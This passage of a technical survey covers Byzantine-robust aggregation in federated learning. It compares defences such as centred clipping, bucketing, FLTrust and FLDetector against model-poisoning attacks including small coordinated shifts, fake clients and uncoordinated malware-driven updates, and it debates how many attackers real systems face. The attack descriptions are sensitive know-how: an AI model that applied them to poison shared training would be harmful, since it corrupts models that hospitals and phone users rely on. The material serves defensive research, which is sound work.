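Some of the spread between honest updates comes from sampling noise, which the server can reduce. Baruch and colleagues hid small shifts in this noise, always in the same direction. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that such attacks succeed to some degree against any method that treats each round separately.

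Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same when someone reshuffles the workers' names in each round. Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean all have this property. If a fraction δ of the workers is Byzantine and the honest gradients have variance σ², the final loss can exceed the minimum by an amount of order

δσ²/μ,

however long training continues. The number μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, so the error is larger when the loss is flat. This result holds even when all workers draw from the same distribution and the loss has a single minimum.

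*Worker momentum* makes use of earlier rounds. Each worker i sends a running average of its gradients:

u_i(t) = β·u_i(t − 1) + (1 − β)·g_i(t).

With β = 0.9 and independent noise, the variance of this average is (1 − β)/(1 + β) = 1/19 of the variance of a single gradient, so the standard deviation falls from σ to about 0.23σ. A shift of σ, which could pass for ordinary noise in a single gradient, is now 4.4 standard deviations from the honest average. Malicious workers can ignore the formula and send any update, but the honest updates now lie much closer together, so a shift must be smaller to stay hidden.

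Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training converges when the server combines momentum with a suitable robust rule. The proof requires the same workers to be Byzantine throughout. If the attacker could control different workers in each round, the lower bound would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so an attacker can't keep returning under new names. Momentum suits hospitals better than phones, because a phone that takes part once has no earlier gradients to average.

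Momentum cannot remove differences between datasets. A hospital with unusual patients sends an unusual gradient in every round, so the running average of its gradients is just as unusual.

### Centred clipping

The same paper proposed *centred clipping*, which limits each worker's influence without discarding any update. The server starts from a guess v, such as the previous round's result, and computes

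v + (1/m)·Σ (x_i − v)·min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖).

Centered clipping takes each worker's deviation from a reference vector v, shortens any deviation longer than τ to length τ, and adds the average of the deviations to v. If f of the m workers are Byzantine, together they can contribute at most fτ/m to the change from v.

In the earlier seven-worker example, the honest values average 1.07 and the attacker sends −50. With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, centred clipping gives 0.99. It can also preserve the influence of the three unusual hospitals. With v = 0.1 and τ = 2.1, the server clips nothing and the result is the honest average of 0.1. Lowering τ to 1 raises the result to 0.43.

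A large τ also lets attackers shift the result. With v = 1.0 and τ = 2.1, the three hospitals would pull it from 1.0 down to 0.37 if they were malicious. The operator has to choose τ without knowing whether they are.

The choice of τ may explain why later results for centred clipping vary so much. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on MNIST with 200 workers. When 10% of the workers reversed their gradients and the workers' data differed greatly, centred clipping reached 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while the median reached 85%. When the data differed less, centred clipping stayed within one percentage point of plain averaging at every proportion of malicious workers, which suggests that τ was too large to restrain the attackers.

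### Bucketing

Another way to protect a minority is to blend the updates before applying a robust rule. The simplest method is *bucketing*:

1. The server shuffles the updates and divides them into groups, or buckets, of s.
2. It averages each bucket.
3. It applies a rule such as Krum or the median to the bucket averages.

With s = 2, the ten hospitals form five pairs. In two-thirds of all possible pairings, each of the three hospitals that sent −2.0 is paired with one that sent 1.0, so three pairs average −0.5 and the median is −0.5. In the remaining third, two of the hospitals that sent −2.0 are paired with each other, and the median is 1.0. Over many rounds, the median therefore averages 0.0, close to the honest average of 0.1, whereas without bucketing it would be 1.0 every time.

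Karimireddy and colleagues proved that bucketing divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by the bucket size s. If that distance was at most ρ² before bucketing, the expected squared error of Krum or the geometric median is of order δρ², where δ is the Byzantine fraction. Earlier analyses gave an error of order ρ², which does not disappear when every worker is honest. For the coordinate-wise median, the new bound is larger by a factor of d, the number of parameters.

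Bucketing also lets a single malicious update corrupt its whole bucket, so the Byzantine fraction may rise by a factor of s. If three of the ten hospitals are malicious, pairing gives them a majority of the buckets two-thirds of the time. The theorem therefore allows buckets of up to four for the median and two for Krum when 10% of workers are Byzantine, and no bucketing when 30% are.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

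*Fixing by Mixing* points out that bucketing can fail in any round, because the shuffle may group similar updates together. An attacker can do the most damage in those rounds. *Nearest-neighbour mixing* avoids this risk by choosing the groups deliberately. The server replaces each update with the average of its m − f nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule.

The table shows the effect on the ten hospitals for different values of f.

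| f | 1.0 becomes | −2.0 becomes | Median after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.63 | −0.13 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.29 | 1.00 |

If the operator expects at most one malicious worker, mixing brings the two groups close together and moves the median most of the way to the honest average. If the operator has to allow for three, mixing does not change the median, because all three unusual hospitals might be malicious.

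The mathematical guarantee follows the same pattern. The m − f nearest updates can differ from the honest group in at most f members, and each outsider among them is at least as close as the honest update it displaced. After mixing, the honest workers' average squared distance from the original honest average is therefore at most 8f/(m − f) times what it was. A rule with coefficient κ then has a coefficient of at most

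(8f/(m − f))·(κ + 1).

When Byzantine workers are a small minority, both this and the minimum for any rule are proportional to f/m, so mixing achieves the best possible result up to a constant factor, though the constant matters in practice. With one Byzantine worker among 100, mixing lowers the upper limit for Krum from 5.9 to 0.56. With ten, the limit is 6.6 without mixing and 6.7 with it, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement.

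Experiments are more informative than these worst-case limits. *Fixing by Mixing* compared the two methods during training and found that nearest-neighbour mixing consistently estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing. Nearest-neighbour mixing requires more computation because the server has to compare every pair of updates.

### Pulling updates towards a trusted direction

A server with trusted data has some evidence about whether the three hospitals are honest, so the minimum error derived above need not apply. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, use such data to correct every update. In each round, their method, BR-DRAG, works as follows:

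1. The server trains on its own data and obtains a reference update r.
2. It rescales each worker's update to the length of r.
3. It replaces each rescaled update g_i with (1 − λ_i)·g_i + λ_i·r, where λ_i = c·(1 − cos θ_i) and θ_i is the angle between the update and r.
4. It averages the results.

With c = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, an update in the same direction as r is unchanged, one at a right angle becomes an equal mixture of itself and r, and one in the opposite direction becomes r. An earlier method, FLTrust, weights each update by the cosine of the angle and discards it if the cosine is negative, so honest workers with unusual data can lose all their influence.

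With c = 0.5, the corrected update's component along r is (1 + cos²θ_i)/2 times the length of r. This is at least half the length of r, so the average keeps moving in the reference direction however many workers are malicious. Each malicious update can still push perpendicular to r by up to 0.65 times the length of r.

Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG with 40 workers, ten of which took part in each round. When 30% of the workers reversed their updates on CIFAR-10, BR-DRAG was 13.4% and 9.8% more accurate than FLTrust at two levels of difference between the workers' data. It also continued to learn when 60% of the workers were malicious, which no method that relies on an honest majority can guarantee.

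These results depend on a large trusted dataset. The server held 3,000 images by default, while CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images divided among 40 workers average 1,250 each. The server could therefore have trained a model on its own data, but the comparison does not include one. Progress with 60% malicious workers may come largely from the server's data. Accuracy fell when the trusted dataset was smaller, contained corrupted images or lacked three of the classes. When classes were missing, the reference direction was wrong for the data that only the workers had.

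### Learning a weight for each worker

FedLAW, the method that Parsa and colleagues propose, needs no trusted dataset. It treats the workers' weights as quantities to learn along with the model. The server looks for a model θ and weights w_i that minimise

Σ w_i·f_i(θ),

where f_i is worker i's loss. The weights add up to 1, no weight may exceed a cap t, and at most s workers may have a non-zero weight. The cap prevents the server from relying on a few workers whose data are easy to fit.

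In each round, the server sends out a trial model made with the current worker weights, and each worker returns its loss and gradient at that model. The server raises a worker's weight if its gradient agrees with the weighted average and lowers it if the reported loss is high, then keeps the s largest weights. This takes two exchanges per round, but the weights settle quickly, so in the experiments the server updated them only in the first 20 rounds. Attacks that begin later would require further weight updates.

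The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 200 workers, 40% of them malicious, and strongly non-identical data. "Combined" means that some malicious workers reversed their gradients and the others sent randomly altered models.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Median | Centred clipping | Bulyan | FedLAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels | 41.2 | 44.9 | 42.2 | 53.6 | 58.9 |
| Reversed gradients | 10.0 | 34.1 | 10.0 | 56.2 | 59.4 |
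| Backdoor | 55.9 | 52.1 | 56.5 | 18.6 | 59.9 |
| Combined | 39.5 | 52.1 | 46.0 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Small shifts | 33.0 | 10.0 | 34.1 | 10.0 | 28.3 |

FedLAW did best under the first four attacks, although Bulyan came close in two of them. Bulyan's guarantee does not cover such a large share of malicious workers.

The last row shows the attack that Baruch and colleagues published in 2019. FedLAW was less accurate than plain averaging under this attack, and the gap was larger on MNIST, at 70.1% against 84.2%. FedLAW favors gradients that agree with one another. In this attack, the malicious workers all make the same small shift, so their gradients agree with one another and largely with those of the honest workers. This probably explains the result, but Parsa and colleagues do not report how well the weights identified malicious workers under this attack, as they do for the other four.

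FedLAW's weights sometimes excluded honest workers. On MNIST, when 10% of workers reversed their gradients and workers' data differed strongly, 29% of the excluded workers were honest. The method also relies on losses that workers report themselves. In one test, malicious workers reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average, which delayed their exclusion from about round 22 to round 28.

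### What a rule can guarantee without identifying anyone

If no more than f workers are malicious, a rule with a finite κ limits the damage they can do, whichever workers they are and whatever they send. For MultiKrum with 10 Byzantine workers out of 100, κ is at most 2.6, so the result is at most √2.6, or about 1.6, times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update.

That is useful early in training, when most honest workers' gradients point in a similar direction. Later, the average honest gradient is so small that an error of the permitted size can reverse the step, as in Xie and colleagues' attack. Momentum and larger batches cannot fully prevent this when the workers' data differ.

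The guarantee concerns the average of the honest workers, so it does not protect each of them. A minority of f or fewer workers can lose all its influence, since the rule has to work even if that minority is malicious. An operator could set f = 1 so that the three unusual hospitals influence the result, but would then have no guarantee against two or three attackers. The right value of f depends on how likely it is that several participants are malicious, which the operator cannot determine from the updates alone.

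## How serious the threat is in deployed systems, 2021–2026

Every guarantee for a robust rule depends on how many workers are malicious, and most of the experiments assume that about a fifth are. In February 2021, two researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst published much stronger attacks under this assumption. In August, they and two researchers at Google argued that the assumption is about 2,000 times too high for systems running on phones.

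### Stronger attacks by a fifth of the workers

In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr have the attacker push the aggregate as far as possible from the average of the honest updates while still getting past the server's rule. Fang and colleagues had found that maximising distance alone fails against the trimmed mean and the median, because the attacker may push the model in a helpful direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr avoid this by first fixing a harmful direction, chosen to suit the dataset, and then maximising only the distance along it.

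A second version of the attack works even when the attacker does not know the aggregation rule. Many rules assume that a harmful update is farther from the honest updates than the honest updates are from one another, so the attacker looks for the most harmful update that does not stand out in this way.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 50 workers, ten of them malicious. The workers' data came from one distribution, which should favour the defences, and the attacker saw only its own workers' data. Each figure is the percentage accuracy of the best global model from the whole run.

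| Rule | No attack | 2020 attack | New attack, rule known | New attack, rule unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6 | 56.4 | 32.3 | 35.9 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 55.1 | 32.3 | 25.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 54.8 | 22.7 | 29.0 |
| Median | 65.5 | 52.9 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| Leave-one-out rejection with trimmed mean | 66.8 | 58.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

Keeping the aggregation rule secret barely helps here. Against Bulyan and the median, the attack designed without knowledge of the rule did slightly more damage than the one tailored to it. With Krum, the model did no better than random guessing even when only 5% of the workers were malicious.

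The last row is the combined error-based and loss-based test from 2020. With this defence, accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.1% to 11.9%. According to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, any harmful direction works against it if the malicious updates are large enough. A trimmed mean would cut off very large values, so the drop suggests that their server took a plain average of the updates that passed the test, in which case a single large update that the test missed would ruin the model. If so, the result shows the danger of relying on the test alone, but not what happens when the server aggregates the remaining updates with a robust rule.

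### Filtering by the direction of greatest variation

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, called divide-and-conquer, based on *spectral filtering*. Malicious workers that push together stretch the set of updates along one direction, and the server looks for that direction:

1. The server picks a random subset of the parameters (10,000 in the experiments) and subtracts the workers' average from each update.
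2. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
3. It scores each update by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. It removes the updates with the highest scores and averages the rest.

The guarantee applies when the average malicious update is far enough from the average honest one. Suppose a fraction ε of the updates is malicious, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two averages is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the distance along that direction separates the groups, with fewer than a fraction ε of each on the wrong side.

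With ε = 0.2, the squared distance must be at least 30σ². Baruch and colleagues' attack shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Over 10,000 parameters that vary independently, this gives a squared distance of 10,000σ², and a shift of 0.055σ per parameter would be enough to reach 30σ². Krum misses such shifts because it compares them with the combined noise in all the parameters, while the spectral filter compares them with the noise in one direction. But the theorem describes entire distributions, and a server with 50 updates can only estimate the direction.

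With the filter, no attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 6.3 points, including one that an attacker with full knowledge designed to defeat it. With the best of the earlier rules, accuracy fell by up to 36.8 points.

The filter failed on data that differ between workers. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from 3,400 people, and each person is one worker. An attacker with full knowledge lowered the accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%. Honest updates also vary strongly in some directions, so the filter can't distinguish malicious variation from honest variation. An attacker with partial knowledge, who saw only its own workers' data, lowered the accuracy to 73.9%. Resampling, which like bucketing mixes the updates before the server filters them, let even this attacker reduce the accuracy by up to 79 points.

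### The case for a much smaller threat

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, asked what it would take to control so many workers. Their main example is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word and had about a billion installations. The table shows how many workers an attacker would have to control to reach various malicious shares in Gboard and two smaller systems.

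| System | 0.01% | 1% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion phones | 100,000 | 10 million | 200 million |
| 50 organisations | less than one | less than one | 10 |
| 10 organisations | less than one | less than one | 2 |

At an estimated price of about $25 per phone, buying 20% of the phones would cost $5 billion, 1% would cost $250 million and 0.01% would cost $2.5 million. An attacker could instead infect other people's phones, but would have to evade malware scanners and Android's integrity checks, and keep the malware working as the app changes. An attacker with that many phones could make money more directly from stolen logins, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share of the phones, but could probably also control the server.

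Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit on the share of workers that alter their updates. They allow 0.1% for workers with poisoned data, since the attacker does not have to break into the training software. These limits come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, and nobody has measured the true shares. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they knew deployed systems well but also had a stake in the answer.

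Attacks weaken further when the server samples only a few workers in each round. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, the largest loss that an attacker with full knowledge caused under the trimmed mean fell from 45.8 to 14.0 points when the server used ten of the 50 workers per round instead of all of them. In about a third of such rounds, the server selects at most one malicious worker.

An attacker is also unlikely to control many of the selected workers by chance. If 1% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 50 workers at random, the chance that ten or more of them are malicious is about one in 14 billion.

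### Plain averaging and norm-bounding at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated federated learning on FEMNIST with 34,000 workers, CIFAR-10 with 1,000, and Purchase (shopping records in 100 classes) with 5,000. The server used 25 or 50 workers per round. They report that accuracy under plain averaging fell by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 on Purchase when 0.01% of the workers sent altered updates. For FEMNIST, the paper's introduction gives a loss of ten points, but its results section gives about two. They concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, contrary to the common belief that one malicious worker can ruin it.

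There is good reason to doubt this conclusion. The reported accuracy is the best that the global model reached in any round, but the paper also reports that under plain averaging the model stops learning as soon as the server selects a single malicious worker. With 50 workers per round and 0.01% of all workers malicious, this happens in about 0.5% of rounds, so the first malicious worker is selected after 200 rounds on average. Most runs therefore have enough time to produce a good model before the first malicious update arrives.

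Real systems may use far more workers per round. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention up to 5,000. With that many, 39% of rounds would include at least one malicious worker. The chance that none of the first ten rounds includes one is less than 1%, so the server would have no good earlier model to return to.

Even the measured losses are not negligible by the researchers' own standard. They argue elsewhere in the paper that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% matters to a service, because a competitor could gain from it and the operator would not notice.

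The evidence is stronger for *norm-bounding*, a defence that takes little computation. The server shortens any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ, which is centred clipping with the reference point fixed at the current global model. If 1% of the sampled workers are malicious, together they can contribute at most τ/100 to the average.

With 1% of workers malicious, norm-bounding, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean all lost less than one point in most tests. When training ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious workers, to check whether small effects accumulate, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lost nothing and norm-bounding lost less than five points.

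Norm-bounding needs about as much computation as plain averaging, while MultiKrum must compare about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 updates. Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10, averaging, norm-bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, but Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, deployed applications nevertheless used only plain averaging in 2021.

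### Fake workers and attacks without coordination

The cost argument depends on the attacker needing real phones. *MPAF*, the 2022 attack by Cao and Gong, uses fake clients, which an attacker can run cheaply on emulators. The fake clients all send updates that pull the global model towards the same randomly chosen model, so the attacker doesn't need training data or the honest clients' updates.

Fake workers add to the total number of workers, so an attacker would need 250 million of them to make up 20% of a system with a billion genuine phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems can keep out that many. They argue that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. The threat from fake workers therefore depends on how well the operator verifies devices, which experiments on aggregation rules can't measure.

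*PoisonedFL* (2024) keeps malicious updates consistent across rounds, so the small effects that a robust rule allows can add up. In earlier attacks, including *MPAF* and the 2020 attack, the malicious workers send similar updates within a round, but their updates may point in different directions from one round to the next, so the effects partly cancel out. If each round shifts the model by one unit, the total shift after 400 rounds is typically about 20 units when the directions are random and independent, compared with 400 units when they are all the same.

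Consistency helps only if malicious workers take part often enough. In the 5,000-round test with 0.1% malicious workers, the server would have selected a malicious worker in at most about 5% of rounds.

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) drops another assumption, that malicious workers coordinate. Attackers who exchange data and agree on their updates need a command server or a botnet, which defenders may detect or shut down. In the *XFED* attack, each infected device acts alone, using its own data and the global models it has received. It does not know the server's aggregation rule or what other workers send. The devices still push the global model in broadly the same direction because they run the same malicious software.

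The table compares the three attacks on EMNIST, another dataset of handwritten characters. The simulation had 50,000 workers, with 500 selected per round. Malicious or fake workers made up 20%. FLAME is a defence against backdoors, and FLTrust relies on trusted data held by the server. The last three columns show the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | *MPAF* | *PoisonedFL* | *XFED* |
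|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.1 | 70.0 | 58.7 | 60.9 |
| Median | 70.9 | 4.0 | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 73.3 | 16.2 | 22.2 | 21.1 |
| MultiKrum | 75.7 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 15.6 |
| FLAME | 73.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 68.0 |
| FLTrust | 70.8 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Sampling alone does not protect a system when a fifth of its workers are malicious. The table also shows that coordination matters less than researchers had assumed, since *XFED* did about as much damage as *PoisonedFL* to the median and the trimmed mean, and far more to FLAME.

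Mouri and colleagues reject the claim that plain averaging is good enough for real systems. Part of their disagreement with Shejwalkar and colleagues comes from how each group measures damage. Mouri and colleagues average the accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, so a model that learns well and then collapses counts as ruined. Shejwalkar and colleagues would count the same run as a success because they use the accuracy from the best round. Averaging over the final rounds is fairer to an operator who has no reliable way to recognise the best model.

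*XFED* does not resolve the criticism that attacks assume too many malicious workers. Its malicious workers don't need to coordinate, but the attacker still has to infect their devices, and 20% of a million workers is 200,000. On MNIST, *XFED* broke five defences, including FLAME, with only 5% of the workers. The MNIST tests went no lower than 1%, a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

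*XFED* also assumes that an attacker can see how the global model changes from round to round. If the server selected 5,000 phones per round from a billion, it would select a given phone once in 200,000 rounds on average. Phones that are not selected do not receive the model in training, so an isolated device would have almost no history. The assumption is much more realistic for an organisation that takes part in every round.

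FLTrust was the most reliable defence in these tests, even with 30% malicious workers, but it needs trusted data with a suitable mix of classes. Its accuracy on the Purchase dataset fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when Mouri and colleagues made that mix more one-sided. They recommend MultiKrum for servers without trusted data if fewer than 20% of workers are malicious.

### Faults in how researchers test defences

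Unrealistic numbers of attackers are one of several problems in this literature. Khan and colleagues examined 50 defence papers from leading venues and found six common faults. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each fault.

| Practice | Share of papers | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only on MNIST | about 30% | Defences look stronger |
| Giving all workers data from one distribution | about 50% | Defences look stronger |
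| Using only simple attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels | about 40% | Defences look stronger |
| Using a slow training method with one step per round | about 40% | Attacks look stronger |
| Not testing systems with many devices and sampling | 76% | Attacks look stronger |
| Reporting only overall accuracy, not results for each worker | 96% | Harm to individual workers stays hidden |

Tests can therefore both overstate and understate the threat, and these errors do not cancel out predictably. For example, a paper might test a defence on easy data against weak attacks while assuming that a fifth of the workers are malicious. Its results would be of little use for judging the threat to a phone keyboard, where attackers are rarer but the data are far more varied, or to a small group of hospitals facing a capable attacker.

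The lack of results for individual workers is especially serious for robust rules, which can suppress updates from a minority of workers with unusual data. Overall accuracy may hardly change when this happens. Khan and colleagues found large differences between workers under the trimmed mean, and recommend reporting accuracy for each worker and each class.

They also ran a larger test of the critique. The workers were 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, and the server picked 50 of them in each of 1,500 rounds, so each user took part 0.22 times on average. The attack had no effect, even on plain averaging. This supports the view that attacks are difficult at such a scale, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr are among the paper's five researchers.

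### Systems with a few organisations

Two malicious hospitals in a consortium of ten make up 20% of the workers, but an attacker would have to control hundreds of millions of phones to reach the same share in a system like Gboard.

Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider altered updates unlikely in such groups because members sign contracts and have professionally maintained systems. An attacker would also need lasting access to the training software, not just a brief break-in to steal data. Several members would have to risk a breach of contract together, or one would have to hack the others and risk prosecution. Mouri and colleagues agree that coordinated attacks are unrealistic in such groups, although most of their experiments use 40 to 100 workers that all take part in every round.

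This argument rests on motives and costs. For groups of organisations, *Back to the Drawing Board* tested only poisoned data, which had no effect even on plain averaging. The poisoned data came from a small share of the organisations' customers or patients, so honest data outweighed it whether the researchers spread these people evenly or concentrated them in a few organisations. That result does not cover an organisation that alters its own update. The argument that an attack needs several members is also weaker for a group of ten than for one of 50.

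Contracts also don't prevent accidents. A hospital whose software scales its data wrongly could send harmful updates in every round. Norm-bounding would limit the damage if those updates are very large, but the server would have to identify the hospital before the fault could be fixed.

### Evidence from real systems

The dispute rests on simulations and cost estimates. Mouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical malware attack on Gboard. To support it, they cite real malware, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment, and Joker, which stole data through Android apps. These cases show that attackers can infect devices and stay hidden, but none involved federated learning.

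Neither *Back to the Drawing Board* nor *XFED* cites a case in which someone poisoned a deployed federated model. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence of safety, because an attack that lowers accuracy by a few points could easily go unnoticed.

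## Scoring workers over many rounds, 2020–2026

A single round often gives too little evidence to tell a malicious worker from an unlucky one. Suppose the server scores every worker in every round, and each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Honest workers average 0 and malicious ones average −0.5. The server flags every worker below −0.25. After one round, it misjudges 40% of the workers. If it first averages each worker's scores over 25 rounds, it misjudges 11%, and over 100 rounds, 0.6%.

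Averaging scores over many rounds removes only random errors. If an honest hospital with unusual patients also has an average score of −0.5, the chance that the server flags it rises from 60% after one round to 99.4% after 100. More rounds help only if malicious workers and honest workers with unusual data have different average scores.

Since 2020, researchers have scored workers using trusted data, each worker's own earlier updates, and estimates of how the model would differ without that worker. A record over many rounds is easier to build in a consortium than among phones. Scoring also requires the server to see individual updates, which encryption can prevent.

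### Agreement with trusted data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, let the server train alongside the workers on a small trusted dataset. In each round, it does the following:

1. It trains the current global model on about 100 trusted examples and obtains its own update g_0.
2. It gives each worker's update g_i a trust score of max(0, cos θ_i), where θ_i is the angle between g_i and g_0.
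3. It rescales every g_i to the length of g_0.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0). Two honest workers send (0.8, 0.6) and (1.2, −1.6), and a malicious worker sends (−30, 40). Their cosines with the server's update are 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6, so the malicious worker gets a weight of zero. Scaling the second honest update to the length of the server's gives (0.6, −0.8), and the weighted average is (0.71, 0). A plain average of the three original updates would be (−9.3, 13).

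Both the cut-off at zero and the rescaling mattered. On MNIST with non-identical data and no attack, FLTrust had an error rate of 0.05. When Cao and colleagues removed the cut-off, the error rate rose to 0.28, again without an attack. When they removed the rescaling, a backdoor attack with magnified updates raised it to 0.94. A server that trained only on its own 100 images had an error rate of 0.21, so the workers' updates accounted for much of FLTrust's accuracy.

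The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 with 20 malicious workers out of 100 and an attacker with full knowledge.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Built against Krum | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Built against the trimmed mean | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Built against FLTrust | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

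Across six datasets, no untargeted attack raised FLTrust's error rate more than 0.04 above the baseline of plain averaging without an attack. Under an attack designed specifically against FLTrust, its error rate stayed close to that baseline with 40 to 60% malicious workers, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist, and in general an attacker who knows how a server computes a score can adapt to it.

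As with Zeno, identical malicious updates cannot mask one another under FLTrust, because the server scores each update on its own.

Cao and colleagues also proved that the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible one stays bounded for any number of malicious workers. The proof assumes a loss with a single minimum and trusted data from the same distribution as the workers' data. The bound grows roughly with √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of trusted examples. With a million parameters and 100 trusted examples, that factor is 100, so the theorem guarantees little for neural networks.

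### When the trusted data are unbalanced

FLTrust's results depend on how well the trusted data match the workers' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the 100 trusted examples from a single class. Each cell gives the error rate without an attack and the error rate under the attack built against FLTrust.

| Share of trusted examples from one class | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
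|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.18 / 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.21 / 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |

Moderate class imbalance does little harm. But when 60% of the examples come from one class, the Fashion-MNIST model still has a low error rate of 0.15 in normal use and becomes useless under attack. An operator who checks only accuracy in normal use would not notice that the model is no longer protected.

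Cao and colleagues point out that Google had employees type on Gboard to create a trusted dataset for next-word prediction. Such data are clean and cheap, but employees may not type like the public.

The cut-off at zero can also exclude honest workers with unusual data. Cao and colleagues measured the overall error rate and how often backdoors succeeded, so their results do not show how often honest workers were excluded.

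### Agreement with a worker's own past

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, avoided trusted data by comparing each worker with itself. If a worker's data stay the same, its gradient changes only because the global model changes, and the server can roughly predict by how much:

predicted g_i(t) = g_i(t − 1) + H·(w(t) − w(t − 1)).

Here w(t) is the global model in round t, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The true H differs between workers and depends on private data. FLDetector uses one estimate for all workers, based on how the aggregated update changed along with the global model over the last ten rounds.

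The server then looks for workers that keep departing from their predictions:

1. It measures the distance between each worker's predicted and actual update.
2. It divides each distance by the sum over all workers, so that rounds are comparable.
3. It averages the result over the last ten rounds to get a suspicion score.
4. It tests whether the scores form more than one cluster. If they do, it splits the workers into two clusters, removes the one with the higher scores and restarts training.

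Consider a model with one parameter and H = 2. A worker whose loss is (w − 3)² has the gradient 2(w − 3). When the global model moves from 1.0 to 1.5, this gradient goes from −4 to −3, and the server's prediction is also −4 + 2 × 0.5 = −3. A worker whose loss is (w + 1)² would move the parameter the other way, and its gradient goes from 4 to 5, also as predicted. The median or Krum might discard one of these two workers, but both have a suspicion score of zero.

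Unusual data can still cause a false alarm if they change the curvature of the loss. If a worker's loss is 3(w − 3)², its gradient goes from −12 to −9, while the server predicts −11. Zhang and colleagues proved that honest workers have lower expected scores than malicious ones, but the proof assumes identical data and plain averaging.

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector on FEMNIST with 300 writers as workers, 84 of them malicious, and started detection in round 50. They combined four attacks with four aggregation rules, and FLDetector found every malicious worker in all 16 cases. It flagged no honest workers when the server used Krum or the median, at most 3% with the trimmed mean, and up to 20%, or about 43 of 216, with plain averaging. The researchers suggest that robust rules give a more accurate estimate of H because the attack distorts the aggregated updates less.

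Removing the workers that FLDetector flagged restored the model's accuracy. With median aggregation, the crafted untargeted attack of 2020 cut accuracy on FEMNIST from 64.4% to 14.3%, and FLDetector brought it back to 63.2%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 27.8% and recovered to 65.9%.

A false-alarm rate of 20% is tolerable only when attackers are common. If three of the 300 writers were malicious and the rate stayed the same, the server would remove about 59 honest writers along with them.

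Detection also got worse when workers' data differed greatly or when many workers were malicious. On CIFAR-10 with 100 workers, it began to decline once more than 20 were malicious for the small-shift attack and more than 30 for the crafted attack.

In two of the backdoor attacks, Zhang and colleagues did not magnify the malicious updates, so the malicious workers only trained on doctored images. Their updates should have been consistent with their own past updates, yet FLDetector caught all of these workers on FEMNIST. The doctored images may have changed the curvature of their loss. If so, FLDetector could also flag honest workers with unusual images.

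The ten-round average also reflects only recent behavior. In another test, malicious workers attacked for 50 rounds out of every 100. Their scores rose quickly, and FLDetector could identify them about ten rounds after the attack began. But their scores fell back to the level of honest workers once the attack stopped, so a server that missed the attack could not detect it from later scores.

Every worker took part in every round of these experiments, as a hospital in a consortium might but a phone would not.

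### Checking whether a worker makes progress

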